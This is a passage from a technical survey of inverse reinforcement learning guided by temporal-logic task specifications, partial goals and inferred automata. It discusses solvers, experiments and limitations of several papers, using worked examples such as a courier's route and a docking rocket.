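The learner looks for the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that satisfy two conditions. Its feature expectations must equal μ(D), which guarantees the learner the same return as the expert, and the formula must hold with probability at least λ. Djeumou and colleagues explain in the 2022 conference version of the paper that they use a probability because a yes-or-no requirement makes no sense when the model is random and the agent has only a partial view.

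The first condition may be impossible to meet, since an expert who sees everything can reach the goal faster than any policy available to the learner. The method therefore relaxes this condition and updates the weights as in ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL, but the mismatch between the expert's features and the learner's may never disappear. If the expert always takes fewer steps than the learner can, the penalty per step grows with every update. The weights then reflect the features on which the learner falls furthest behind, which can be quite different from the expert's preferences. This is probably one reason a separate constraint on the policy helps, since the task formula still applies when the weights are distorted.

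### The one nonconvex constraint

Each update requires a solution to the forward problem, which is much harder in a POMDP. The optimal policy may even need unlimited memory. Djeumou and colleagues first remove time from the problem by describing a policy by how often it visits each state. Let d(s) be the expected discounted number of visits to s, and d(s, a) the number of those visits on which the agent takes action a. Then

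- the feature expectations are Σ φ(s, a) d(s, a), which is linear in the counts;
- the causal entropy is −Σ d(s, a) log( d(s, a) / d(s) ), which is concave;
- the counts must balance, so that d(s) = P₀(s) + γ Σ T(s | s′, a) d(s′, a), where P₀(s) is the probability of starting in s and the sum runs over all previous states and actions.

In an ordinary MDP nothing else is needed, apart from requiring that the counts are non-negative and that the action counts in each state add up to d(s). Maximising a concave function under linear constraints is a convex problem, so a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. A POMDP adds one more constraint, which says that the agent may choose its actions only by what it observes:

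d(s, a) = d(s) Σ_z O(z | s) π(a | z)

The right-hand side multiplies two unknowns, the visits and the policy, which makes the problem nonconvex. Suppose two cells in a row look the same, and the agent can go on or stop in each. "Always go on" visits each cell once, and "always stop" visits only the first. If the problem were convex, the average of these two sets of visit counts would also be allowed. On average, the agent would visit the first cell once and go on from it 0.5 times, then visit the second cell 0.5 times and go on every time. To produce these counts, the agent would have to go on with probability 0.5 in the first cell and 1 in the second, which is impossible if it cannot tell them apart.

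### Linearise, check, repeat

To deal with the product, their solver, SCPForward, replaces it with a linear approximation around the last solution, solves the resulting linear program, and repeats. (The name comes from sequential convex programming, the general technique.) If the last policy was π̂ with visit counts d̂, the approximation is

d(s, a) + k(s, a) = d̂(s) Σ_z O(z | s) π(a | z) + ( d(s) − d̂(s) ) Σ_z O(z | s) π̂(a | z)

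The extra term k(s, a) is a slack variable. The linearised constraints can contradict one another even when the original problem has a solution. The slack variable allows the program to violate them for a large penalty, so it always returns a result.

The approximation is good only for small changes. Suppose the last policy visited a state 10 times and took an action there half the time. If the new one visits 12 times and takes it with probability 0.6, the true count for the action is 7.2 and the approximation gives 7. If the new one visits 20 times and takes it with probability 0.9, the true count is 18 and the approximation gives 14. SCPForward therefore uses a trust region, which keeps each new probability between π̂/ρ and ρπ̂. With the published starting value of ρ = 1.01, a probability of 0.5 can move only to between 0.495 and 0.505. One round goes as follows:

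1. Linearise the constraint around the current policy and its true visit counts.
2. Solve the linear program within the trust region to get a candidate policy.
3. Compute the candidate's true visit counts from the balance equations, which are linear once the policy is fixed, and use them to calculate the objective it really achieves.
4. If the objective has improved, keep the candidate and widen the trust region by a factor of 1.5. If it has not, discard the candidate and narrow the region by the same factor.
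5. Stop when the region is very small.

The third step is the verification step, which the authors present as new in schemes of this kind. Other schemes linearise around the program's own approximate counts, so errors can build up from round to round. Here every round starts from counts that some real policy produces. (The published numbers cannot be quite what the code uses, since dividing 1.01 by 1.5 gives a region with nothing in it.)

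The result is a locally optimal policy, which can send the weights in the wrong direction. For any fixed policy, the objective is linear in θ, so the best achievable objective is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex in θ, even in a POMDP. But the weight update follows the slope of this convex function only if the solver has found the globally optimal policy.

### Adding the formula

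The solver treats the formula as a constraint on the policy. As with the product MDP, a preprocessing step adds an automaton to the model, so that satisfying the formula means reaching a set of target states from which the formula holds with probability 1. SCPForward needs a second set of visit counts, without discounting, to compute the probability of reaching these states. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.999, discounted counts would put that probability at only about 0.9 for a policy certain to arrive after 100 steps.

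The bound on this probability is softer than the problem statement suggests, because it also has a slack variable. Without one, the linear program might have no solution. Each unit of shortfall lowers the objective by 10, so missing λ by 0.1 lowers it by 1, and a policy can make up that loss by collecting more reward under the current weights. Zhou and Li's algorithm, by contrast, only returns policies that have passed the model checker. SCPForward does compute the true probability for every candidate, so a user can see whether the final policy meets the bound. Once it does, raising the probability further adds nothing to the objective, whereas Wen and colleagues' satisfaction term rewards every increase.

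### What the formula added in the maze

In the maze experiment, the reward has three features: a penalty for each step, a bonus for reaching the goal and a penalty for the bad cells. The agent slips on one move in ten. The formula is "always not bad", with λ = 0.9. Djeumou and colleagues collected 10 demonstrations from each of two experts, one that sees the whole maze and one that has the learner's limited view but 15 memory states. They trained policies with one memory state or ten, with and without the formula, and scored them by the true reward.

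Without the formula, memoryless policies earned 57% less when they learned from the expert who sees everything than from the one with limited sight. Policies with ten memory states earned 18% less. With the formula, the choice of expert made almost no difference. The expert who sees everything earns slightly more than the other, so these losses occur because its demonstrations are harder to use, not because they are worse.

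They also compared their method with GAIL, which imitates an expert without producing an explicit reward. They trained GAIL on the fully visible maze and then converted its policy using beliefs, which gave GAIL a considerable advantage. Their method still did better in every setting except the memoryless one without the formula.

The maze formula, "always not bad", may in effect also require the agent to reach the goal. An agent that walked back and forth along the top row forever would satisfy the formula as written, because it would never enter a bad cell. But the solver counts a run as successful only when it reaches a target state. The goal is the only cell from which the formula is certain to hold whatever the agent does next, because the run ends there. If the preprocessing step builds the target set from such cells, the constraint requires the agent to reach the goal with probability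 0.9. Part of the improvement would then come from specifying the destination, which the demonstrations already show.

### Where the formula helped and where it did not

The supplement to the 2021 paper repeats the comparison on five more grid tasks. In Rocks, the agent must collect a valuable rock from among possibly dangerous ones and leave. In Obstacle, it must find the exit without hitting anything. In Evade, it must reach a destination without being caught by a faster player, and in Intercept it must catch a player who is trying to leave. In Avoid, it must reach the exit undetected by two players who patrol fixed routes at speeds it cannot predict. The agent does not know the routes.

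| Task | Formula | λ | Effect of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Always not bad | 0.9 | Removes nearly all the loss from asymmetry |
| Rocks | Eventually at the exit | 0.995 | Reduces the loss from asymmetry |
| Obstacle | No collision until the exit | 0.9 | Reduces the loss from asymmetry |
| Evade | Eventually at the destination | 0.98 | Higher reward, less variation between runs |
| Intercept | Eventually catch the player | 0.98 | None |
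| Avoid | Not detected until the exit | 0.98 | Learning fails without it |

Djeumou and colleagues explain the result for Intercept by noting that memoryless policies are already optimal there and that the reward features can express everything in the formula. The demonstrations and features were therefore enough without the formula.

In Avoid, by contrast, the policy learned without the formula stays where it is until it senses a player close by. It seems to have learned only to avoid detection and collisions, and because each step is penalised, its total reward keeps falling. With the formula, the learned policy is optimal. An agent that never moves cannot satisfy "not detected until the exit", so the formula rules out the behaviour learned without it. This is strong evidence that the formula matters in Avoid, but much of the information it adds is the goal of the task. The experiment gives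 less evidence about whether a formula helps a learner recover finer preferences.

A formula might also reduce the number of demonstrations the learner needs. Djeumou and colleagues tested this in the maze with 5, 10 and 15 demonstrations from the expert with limited sight, so that asymmetry would not affect the results. Policies learned with the formula earned clearly more reward, even with the fewest demonstrations. The effect was much larger for memoryless policies, whose rewards ranged from roughly 20 to 40, than for policies with five memory states, which all earned around 40 or more.

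### How far the solver scales

Djeumou and colleagues compared SCPForward with existing POMDP solvers on the forward problem, where the reward is given, with a one-hour time limit. Only SARSOP, which plans over beliefs, was competitive on the larger problems. "Slips" in the table means that moves sometimes fail.

| Problem | States | SCPForward: reward | SCPForward: seconds | SARSOP: reward | SARSOP: seconds |
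|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, memoryless | 17 | 39.24 | 0.1 | 47.83 | 0.24 |
| Rocks, memoryless | 550 | 19.68 | 12.2 | 19.83 | 0.05 |
| Intercept, slips | 1,321 | 19.81 | 13.2 | 19.81 | 81.2 |
| Evade, slips | 2,081 | 96.79 | 26.3 | 95.28 | 3,600 |
| Avoid, no slips | 2,241 | 9.86 | 34.7 | 9.86 | 9.2 |
| Avoid, slips | 2,241 | 9.86 | 14.6 | 9.86 | 210.5 |
| Avoid, larger grid | 19,797 | 9.72 | 3,503 | none | – |
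| Evade, larger grid | 36,361 | 94.97 | 3,600 | none | – |

SARSOP is better on the small problems but finds no policy on the two largest. On the problems in between, it is almost four times faster in Avoid without slips, about 14 times slower in Avoid with slips, and at least two orders of magnitude slower in Evade. These results are more mixed than the supplement's summary, which gives the Evade figure for large problems in general.

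Solving a POMDP with 36,361 states within an hour is an advance over methods limited to tens of states. But IRL has to solve the forward problem again after every weight update. Although starting each time from the previous policy should shorten later rounds considerably, the table does not show that learning a reward on the largest grid is practical.

### A simulated robot and two doubtful sentences

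*Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2022) extends this work and adds a simulated ground robot. The POMDP has 3,350 states, the learner gets 10 demonstrations, and the reward is a weighted sum of five features. The specification is "not on gravel until at the goal", with λ = 0.9. This example is closer to the courier's situation than the maze is, because the specification covers one kind of ground and the learner has to infer the robot's other trade-offs from the demonstrations.

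How much the robot had to learn from the demonstrations depends on what "until" means. Under the standard definition, "p until q" is true only if q happens at some point, so the formula requires the robot to reach the goal, although the extension says it does not. The paper relies on the standard definition when it defines "eventually q" as "true until q". If "until" could hold without q ever happening, every run would satisfy "true until q", and "eventually" would mean nothing. (A separate operator, "weak until", expresses a prohibition without requiring arrival.) With the standard operator, a robot that stays on the grass forever violates the formula. The specification therefore includes the destination as well as the ban on gravel, and an improvement in reaching the goal is not evidence that the robot inferred the destination from its 10 demonstrations.

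The other sentence gives the size of the effect as a 294% difference between policies, but the direction of the comparison appears to be reversed relative to the paper's own figures. Quoting that number as a measure of how much a formula helps would be unwise.

### When the model is missing too

The method requires the transition probabilities and the observation probabilities O(z | s). It uses them to turn observations into beliefs, compute visit counts and check the formula. An error in either set of probabilities would therefore affect both the learned weights and the reported probability of satisfying the formula. The user must also choose the number of memory states in advance.

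*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) relaxes some of these assumptions, but does not use a temporal-logic formula. It requires neither the observation probabilities nor a solution to the forward problem, but it applies only to POMDPs in which the agent gathers evidence and decides when to stop.

Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study hospital records that omit something the doctors could see. Suppose doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records leave out blood pressure, ordinary IRL may infer that B is the better treatment and that doctors are wrong 25% of the time. It is equally possible that every decision was right and the reason is missing from the data.

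Benac and colleagues' algorithm also builds on maximum causal entropy, but it estimates values from recorded transitions and so needs no transition model. It first fits one reward shared by all the records. It then holds that reward fixed and looks for the smallest correction to it for each patient's record that makes the doctors' actions look near-optimal. Large corrections suggest that the records omit much relevant information. In tests on navigation tasks, a cancer simulator and intensive-care data, they report that the corrections grew with the amount of information withheld and changed little when the missing features were unimportant.

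This estimates how much the learner cannot see, whereas a task specification is meant to make up for it. The estimate depends on the doctors having been right, so any mistake they made also counts as missing information. The corrections don't show that blood pressure was the missing variable, so someone who knows how the doctors work has to supply that.

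## Learning the task structure from the demonstrations as well

Even researchers get formulas wrong. Wen, Papusha and Topcu's formula for the 10-by-10 grid enforced the order of visits only because nothing could leave the yellow cell, and Djeumou and colleagues misdescribed what "until" required of their simulated robot. A courier's manager is unlikely to do better, so some researchers want the learner to infer the task structure too. The courier's recordings, for example, already show that she always visits the depot before the customer and never steps on the railway line.

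Wang (2021), in *WFA-IRL*, argues that writing down every requirement of a complex task is hard, but an expert can easily show good and bad attempts. If the expert picks up a key only when the door is locked, her demonstrations contain both the rule and its condition. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, add that human apprentices can often judge whether a job was done properly long before they can do it themselves. A robot with the same ability could check its own attempts.

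Other arguments concern the form of the learner's output. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, prefer formulas to rewards because people can read and correct them. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, point out that two learned formulas can be joined with "and", whereas the effect of adding two rewards depends on their scales and the discount factor. In their example, a robot must reach a charging tile without touching lava. Maximum entropy IRL found a reward that worked on the original grid, but when they removed one charging tile and kept the reward, the best path led through the lava. The formula "never touch lava" rules out that path on both grids.

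### Scoring a formula against chance

A formula that every demonstration satisfies may still be worthless, because every possible run might satisfy it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore compare two numbers. One is p, the share of the demonstrations that satisfy the formula. The other is q, the probability that a run of random actions would satisfy it. They exclude formulas with p below q and treat the rest as equally likely at the start. After n demonstrations, the probability of a formula is approximately proportional to

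exp( n [ p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ] )

When every demonstration satisfies the formula, this score is simply (1/q)ⁿ.

Suppose the courier makes three stops per run, and each stop is the depot, the customer or a café. If she chose each stop at random, all 27 possible runs would be equally likely. In each of four recorded runs, she visits the depot before the customer.

| Formula | Random runs that satisfy it | Score after four runs |
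|---|---|---|
| Anything is allowed | 27 of 27 | 1 |
| Eventually visit the customer | 19 of 27 | 4.1 |
| Visit the customer, but never before the depot | 6 of 27 | 410 |

All three formulas fit the recordings, but the last is 100 times as probable as the one above it, because a courier who chose at random would rarely satisfy it. The method also tolerates mistakes. If she forgot the parcel on one run and went straight to the customer, the score of the last formula would fall to about 12 but would still be the highest.

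Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the method on a grid with lava, water, drying tiles and charging tiles. The robot already had the rule about lava. Five demonstrations were meant to teach it not to recharge while wet, which requires remembering whether it has visited a drying tile since it was last in the water. The learner chose among 930 candidate formulas and found exactly this rule in about 95 seconds. Most of the computation goes into q, which the algorithm had to compute for only 172 candidates. The test covered a single task and used a list of candidates that the researchers designed, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

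### Too many formulas fit

The main objection to inferring formulas is that a great many of them fit any small set of demonstrations. Suppose the courier happened to stop at the café between the depot and the customer on all four runs. The formula "depot, then café, then customer" fits only 1 random run in 27, so its score is 27⁴, or 531,441. That is 1,296 times the score of the intended formula, so the learner infers that the task requires the café stop.

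Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that if several formulas fit the same demonstrations and each implies the next, the strictest always scores highest. They use this result to speed up the search by skipping weaker candidates. But the strictest possible formula would allow only the recorded runs, and the learner avoids returning it only if the set of candidates excludes it.

Rare dangers cause the opposite problem. If a random run touches the railway line only 1% of the time, the formula "never touch the railway line" has q = 0.99, and each demonstration that avoids the line raises the formula's odds by only about 1%. The learner would need about 300 such demonstrations to favour the ban by 20 to 1 over having no rule, whereas the courier's manager could state the ban in one line.

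One reply to the objection is to build expectations about tasks into the learner. Shah and colleagues consider only formulas made from three kinds of clause: conditions that must always hold, subtasks that must be completed, and pairs of subtasks that must happen in a given order. They put a prior probability on each combination. Their learner has no model of the environment, so it cannot compute q. Instead it assumes that a demonstration has a one-half chance of satisfying any given clause by luck, so each demonstration that satisfies an extra clause doubles the odds of that clause. Ten such demonstrations multiply the odds by 1,024. The learner produces a probability distribution over formulas, so a user can see how uncertain it is.

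In a simulated navigation task with five sites, three of which had to be visited in a fixed order, ten demonstrations were enough to put the true formula among the five most probable. In another task with four sites in a fixed order, a prior that allows separate chains of subtasks eventually led to the exact formula, but a prior that favours branching orders did not, even with 30 demonstrations.

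In a test with real people, the learner mistook a habit for a rule. Six participants set a dinner table 71 times in all while a motion-capture system tracked their wrists and eight pieces of tableware. They had to keep their wrists away from a centrepiece, place every piece the meal required, and put down the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. With the separate-chains prior, the true formula was always among the top five. With the branching prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula also required the fork to go down before the spoon, an order that participants had followed in all but four demonstrations. A learner that tolerates occasional mistakes cannot easily distinguish such a habit from a rule that people sometimes break.

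The extra rule does little harm in the dinner table example, since a robot that obeys it still sets the table correctly. But the researchers had to supply the labels, the candidate subtasks and the kinds of clause, so the learner only had to choose among combinations of them. A learner can't find a rule about the railway line on the courier's map unless someone has labelled the line, however many recordings it has.

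### Preferring short formulas

Another reply is to prefer simple explanations. Kasenberg and Scheutz search for short formulas that the demonstrator violates less than a random agent would. They measure violation by the smallest number of time steps one would have to delete from a run to make it satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. A yes-or-no measure would not distinguish a run that breaks "always stay on the road" once from a run that never touches the road. Their program returns every formula it finds that no other formula beats on both length and violation.

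A small test by Kasenberg and Scheutz shows why the learner should consider the demonstrator's actions as well as the states they lead to. The environment has a good state and a bad state, and the action "try" reaches the good state only 1% of the time. The demonstrator tries at every step and nearly always fails. When formulas were scored by the states the demonstrator reached, 18 of 20 searches returned "always false", which no run can satisfy. When they were scored by the actions the demonstrator chose, all 20 searches found the correct formula, "always good".

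Their other test involves a robot vacuum cleaner with a limited battery. The intended formula required the robot to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. The program generated this formula during the search, but no search returned it as one of the best. It ranked below "always eventually clean", which is shorter and scored slightly better. Kasenberg and Scheutz think the shorter formula is arguably a better description, because it leads to identical behaviour. That is reasonable in this environment, where vacuuming is the only way to remove dirt. But if the robot could also hide the dirt from its sensor, the difference between the two formulas would matter, and the demonstrations contain no evidence about which one was intended.

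The search is also slow. Scoring by actions took about nine hours on average in the vacuum-cleaner environment, which has only 77 states. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that ordinary IRL could probably have recovered a suitable reward faster in both tests.

### Asking the demonstrator

A learner that can ask questions can find out whether the coffee break is part of the job by asking what happens without it. *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian, Xu and colleagues, 2020) builds on L*, a standard algorithm for learning an automaton by asking questions. L* compares histories. If the same continuation succeeds after one history and fails after another, the two histories must lead to different automaton states. For the courier, "go to the customer" completes the job after a visit to the depot but not at the start, so the automaton needs at least two states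 before the job is done.

The method learns the automaton and the reward in alternation:

1. The learner proposes sequences of events and asks whether each completes the task. The demonstrator carries out each sequence in the environment to find out, and the successful runs become demonstrations.
2. L* builds a task automaton from the answers.
3. The learner forms the product MDP and fits a reward to the demonstrations by maximum causal entropy.
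4. It simulates the resulting policy and measures how often the policy completes the task. If the success rate is high enough, it stops.
5. Otherwise it looks for a counterexample, a sequence of events on which the automaton and the true outcome disagree, and returns to step 1.

The reward is a neural network instead of a weighted sum of features. Its inputs are the 7-by-7 patch of map around the agent, the automaton state and the action, so the researchers don't have to design reward features by hand.

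In the experiments, an aircraft flies over a map and visits regions dominated by buildings, trees, barrels or stones. The hardest of the three tasks is to visit buildings, trees, barrels, stones and then buildings again, and any other order is an irreversible failure. At one point the learner's automaton accepted the correct sequence but also allowed the aircraft to recover after visiting a region out of order. A counterexample can expose this kind of error, and for every task the learner found an automaton equivalent to the true one within three rounds.

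Memarian and colleagues compared their method with two others that also learn a neural reward, one with no memory and one with four bits of memory that record whether the aircraft has visited each type of region. They trained each method on one map and tested it on ten new random maps. On the hardest task, their method succeeded 96% of the time, the four-bit version 11% and the memoryless version 0.3%. The four-bit version fails because a bit that is already set cannot record a second visit to the buildings. On the easiest task, where this problem does not arise, the four-bit version succeeded 93% of the time and their method 95%.

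So the right kind of memory matters a great deal when a task repeats a step. The experiment is weaker evidence that the learner must infer the automaton, because it doesn't compare the inferred automaton with one written by hand or with a memory that just stores the last few regions. It also doesn't test whether a linear reward would have been enough, because all the methods use neural rewards.

The questions also change the problem, because a learner that can find out whether any sequence completes the task has access to a sparse reward, which plain IRL does not provide. Someone also has to carry out the sequences that fail, which is harmless in a simulator but could be dangerous for a courier who has to walk along the railway line to answer a question about it. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest a gentler form of question, in which the learner proposes a new or altered environment and asks the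 expert to demonstrate the task there.

### Learning from failed runs

Wang uses recordings of failures instead of questions. The method learns a weighted finite automaton, which computes a number for each sequence of events instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. The automaton's state is a list of numbers α, and each event σ multiplies it by a matrix W_σ. A sequence counts as success if the final α, multiplied by a fixed list of weights β, reaches a threshold.

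The learner finds these matrices from a table of scores called a Hankel matrix. Each row is a history, each column is a continuation, and each entry is the score of the two joined. For example, if the task is to take a key and then open a door, and a run scores 1 only if it does exactly that, then the entry for the history "take key" and the continuation "open door" is 1.

| History | Nothing more | Open door | Take key, open door |
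|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Took key | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Took key, opened door | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No row is a combination of the others, so the table has rank 3. The smallest weighted automaton for the task therefore has three numbers in its state, which here correspond to the three stages of the task. With real data, the table is much larger and the learner can fill in only part of it. The learner recovers the matrices using singular value decomposition, a standard way of approximating a table by one of lower rank.

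The learner then trains a neural network that gives each action a cost, which is a negative reward. For each candidate cost function, it finds the lowest-cost path that the automaton classifies as a success, then adjusts the network to make the expert's actions more likely. The learner trains the cost network only on successful runs, but it also uses failed runs to train the automaton. Both the search and the automaton require known labels, and the environment must be known and deterministic.

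Wang tested the method in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In one task the agent takes a key, opens a door and reaches a goal. In another it opens three doors in a row. In the hardest it moves a ball that blocks a door, takes the key, opens the door and picks up a box. Each task had two training sets, one with an optimal expert and one with an expert who sometimes made mistakes. Each set contained 32 expert runs and 128 failed random runs. The table gives the average return on 64 new random layouts, where higher is better. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy the expert's actions directly.

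| Task and expert | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Planning, no automaton | Planning with automaton | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, optimal | 0.364 | 0.483 | 0.683 | 0.797 | 0.798 |
| Key and door, imperfect | 0.253 | 0.429 | 0.514 | 0.708 | 0.718 |
| Three doors, optimal | 0.338 | 0.274 | 0.652 | 0.776 | 0.776 |
| Three doors, imperfect | 0.307 | 0.185 | 0.488 | 0.642 | 0.668 |
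| Blocked door, optimal | 0.284 | 0.342 | 0.566 | 0.733 | 0.734 |
| Blocked door, imperfect | 0.192 | 0.257 | 0.390 | 0.602 | 0.639 |

The full method nearly matches the optimal expert. The version without an automaton plans a path to the goal in the ordinary MDP, so comparing the two versions separates the benefit of the automaton from the benefit of planning. With optimal demonstrations, planning accounts for more than half of the full method's lead over the better imitation method on every task. With imperfect demonstrations, the automaton contributes more than planning on two of the three tasks, so it seems more useful when the expert's actions are less reliable.

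Even with failed runs, the learner can still treat an expert's habits as rules. In the blocked-door task, the optimal expert in the training set always moved the ball before picking up the key. On one new layout, carrying the key towards the door first was shorter, but the automaton did not count that order as a success, so the agent took a longer route. Demonstrations from imperfect experts also led to larger automata for the same tasks. The best rank for the key-and-door task was 5 with optimal demonstrations and 9 with imperfect ones, which suggests that some of the extra structure describes the demonstrator rather than the task.

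### What a reward machine can recover

A learner with unlimited demonstrations could avoid mistaking coincidences for rules, but some parts of the task would remain ambiguous. The clearest results on this concern reward machines. A reward machine is a task automaton that also pays a reward on each transition. The courier's machine could have two nodes, "empty-handed" and "carrying". It moves from the first to the second at the depot and pays nothing, then moves back at the customer and pays 1. (Its states are called nodes to distinguish them from those of the MDP.)

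*Learning Reward Machines* (2021) describes one approach for an agent that can see its rewards, which is to look for the smallest machine that reproduces them. In IRL the rewards are hidden. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) ask what a learner can recover from behaviour when it sees neither the rewards nor the machine's current node. They assume that the expert follows the maximum-entropy policy for the true machine, and that the learner knows the expert's probability of taking each action in each state after each history of labels.

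If the expert acts differently in the same state after two histories, as at the courier's junction, those histories must lead to different nodes. The learner collects all such pairs of histories and passes them to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical constraints. The learner first tries a machine with one node, then two, and so on until the constraints have a solution. It then runs ordinary IRL on the product MDP, with features that make the reward depend only on the node and the next label.

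Shehab and colleagues prove that this recovers a machine that produces exactly the same behaviour as the true one in the given environment, provided the learner sees histories up to length |S|u², where |S| is the number of MDP states and u is an upper limit on the number of nodes. This length is enough because a longer history must repeat some combination of MDP state, node in the true machine and node in the learned one. Cutting out the loop gives a shorter history that ends in the same combination, so longer histories add no information.

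This limit is very cautious. In one test, the agent patrols four rooms in order on a grid of 16 cells. The true machine has four nodes, so the theorem requires histories of 256 steps, but six steps were enough to recover the machine up to the names of its nodes. The number of constraints still grows quickly. Histories of six steps produced 168,341 conflicting pairs, which fell to 7,264 when the researchers assumed that staying in a room makes no difference to the task.

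Different machines can produce the same behaviour. In another test, a robot stacks blocks into one configuration and then another, and should avoid a bad configuration on the way. After success, the robot receives a reward of 1 at every later step. Passing through the bad configuration gives a reward of 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. In both cases the robot's later actions don't affect its reward, so the maximum-entropy policy chooses among them at random. The demonstrations therefore show the same random behaviour after success and after failure. The learner found more than 1,000 machines with up to four nodes that fit this behaviour.

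Shehab and colleagues choose the smallest machine, which has three nodes. It can reproduce the behaviour by giving different rewards for the two outcomes, even though both lead to the same node. This is enough to predict what the robot will do here, but an engineer could not use the machine's final node to check whether a run had failed. The equivalence also holds only for the environment in which the expert acted. If the courier's town has no café, we cannot tell from her behaviour how the machine would respond to one. Whether such gaps matter on a new map is a question of identifiability.

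Assuming that the expert is a maximum-entropy agent is also generous. Such an agent tries every action occasionally, so enough recordings will show how it behaves after every kind of mistake, whereas recordings of a courier who never forgets the parcel can't show what the courier would do after forgetting it. With a finite set of recordings, the learner can also only estimate the action probabilities. If the courier turned left seven times out of ten after one history and six times out of ten after another, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the current method would create a new node for it. Shehab and colleagues leave learning from finite demonstrations to future work.

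## Giving subgoals, partial goals or instructions in words

The courier's manager may not be able to write a correct formula, and a learner that infers the rules from a few recordings may decide that the café stop is compulsory. But the manager could easily tell a new courier to go through the depot or keep away from the railway line, or that a minute's delay costs the firm 50 pence. None of these remarks specifies the whole task. Several research groups want learners to use such partial information, because people give it naturally when they teach, and it can remove some of the ambiguity that demonstrations leave.

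### Demonstrating only the part that went wrong

People often teach a complex task by dividing it into smaller ones. Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build a method on this habit. A person names subgoals, which are states that a successful run has to pass through, such as the doorway between two rooms. The method then works as follows:

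1. The person gives one or two complete demonstrations, and the learner fits a first reward by maximum entropy IRL.
2. From a random starting state, the learner tries to reach each subgoal in turn.
3. If it takes too long to reach one, the person demonstrates that leg only.
4. The learner refits the reward to all the demonstrations, uses its own failed attempts as examples of what to avoid, and tries again.

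"Too long" means more than the minimum number of steps plus a fixed allowance. In the conference version of the paper, Pan and Shen (2018) set the allowance at 5 steps for easy tasks and 20 for hard ones. If the courier's round has legs of 30, 10 and 20 steps and the learner fails only on the 10-step leg, a correction takes 10 steps of demonstration instead of 60.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on grids of 12 by 12, 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 cells, and in a parking simulation with about 5,000 states. They compared it with ordinary maximum entropy IRL, with a version in which the expert repeats the whole task after each failure, and with a version that uses random subgoals. They report that their method needed only a fraction of the demonstration data used by ordinary IRL, but they show the reduction only as curves, without a percentage. Random subgoals worked on the smallest grid but failed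 on the 16-by-16 grid, so the choice of subgoals seems to matter. On the largest grid, the method at first did slightly worse than repeating the whole task.

We can learn little about human effort from the experiments, because a shortest-path algorithm produced the demonstrations and people only named the subgoals. The comparison with ordinary IRL may also be unfair. All the methods trained for the same number of iterations, and Pan and colleagues suggest that ordinary IRL needed more iterations because it had much more data to fit.

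The subgoals determine where the learner gets extra demonstrations, but the reward (a neural network here) doesn't depend on which subgoals the agent has reached. The method therefore can't help at the courier's junction, where the correct turn depends on whether she has the parcel. Pan and colleagues argue that extra demonstrations around a subgoal will raise its reward, which they consider desirable. But suppose each step subtracts 1 from the agent's total reward and entering the doorway adds 3. Stepping out and back in then gains 1, so the agent does best by going in and out of the doorway forever. A task automaton could prevent this by rewarding only the first entry.

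### Completing a partly known goal

A manager who knows how much a minute's delay matters could give the learner that weight directly. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes this in *Goal completion*, which extends Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning algorithm. The learner knows the MDP and the reward features, the reward is linear, and a person states some of the weights relative to one another. The learner infers the remaining weights from demonstrations, using the original algorithm but considering only weights that agree with the stated ones.

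In Armstrong's example, a rocket starts at rest, 36 squares from a space station, and must arrive with zero velocity. Each turn, the rocket moves by its current velocity and then changes that velocity by up to 3 in either direction. Every turn before docking carries a penalty of 1. A velocity change of 2 adds a penalty of 10, because it makes passengers uncomfortable, and a change of 3 adds a penalty of 1,000, because it kills some of them. The learner is given the value of docking and the penalty for each turn, but not the penalties for velocity changes. The expert speeds up by 1 for six turns and slows down by 1 for six turns, so the trip takes 12 turns.

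The expert could have completed the trip in 10 turns with velocity changes of +2, +2, +1, 0, +1, −1, −1, −1, −1 and −2, which would have saved two turns but included three changes of size 2. The expert didn't do this, so, ignoring discounting, the penalty for each change of size 2 must be at least two-thirds of the penalty for a turn. This is consistent with the true penalty of 10, but also with a penalty of 1 or 500. The demonstration also doesn't show how much worse a change of 3 is than a change of 2, because the expert makes neither.

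People might be able to supply the missing trade-off from another source. Armstrong suggests that actuaries may already have calculated how discomfort or injury compares with death. People could also demonstrate an emergency in which some hard acceleration is justified, such as a rocket carrying urgently needed medicine. Stated weights could also help when demonstrators are inconsistent. If people have decided on a price for a human life, the learner can treat deviations from it in their behaviour as noise instead of fitting them.

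The problem is harder when a feature is missing. Suppose changes of 3 are impossible and the learner has no feature for changes of 2. Under the stated weights, the best policy docks after 9 turns, so its feature expectations differ from the expert's. If the learner may also consider the opposite weights, it finds a policy that never docks. With a discount factor of 0.99, it can then match the expert's known features exactly by rushing to the station with probability 97% and otherwise never docking. The expert doesn't want this, but matching features guarantees the expert's performance only if the features include everything that matters.

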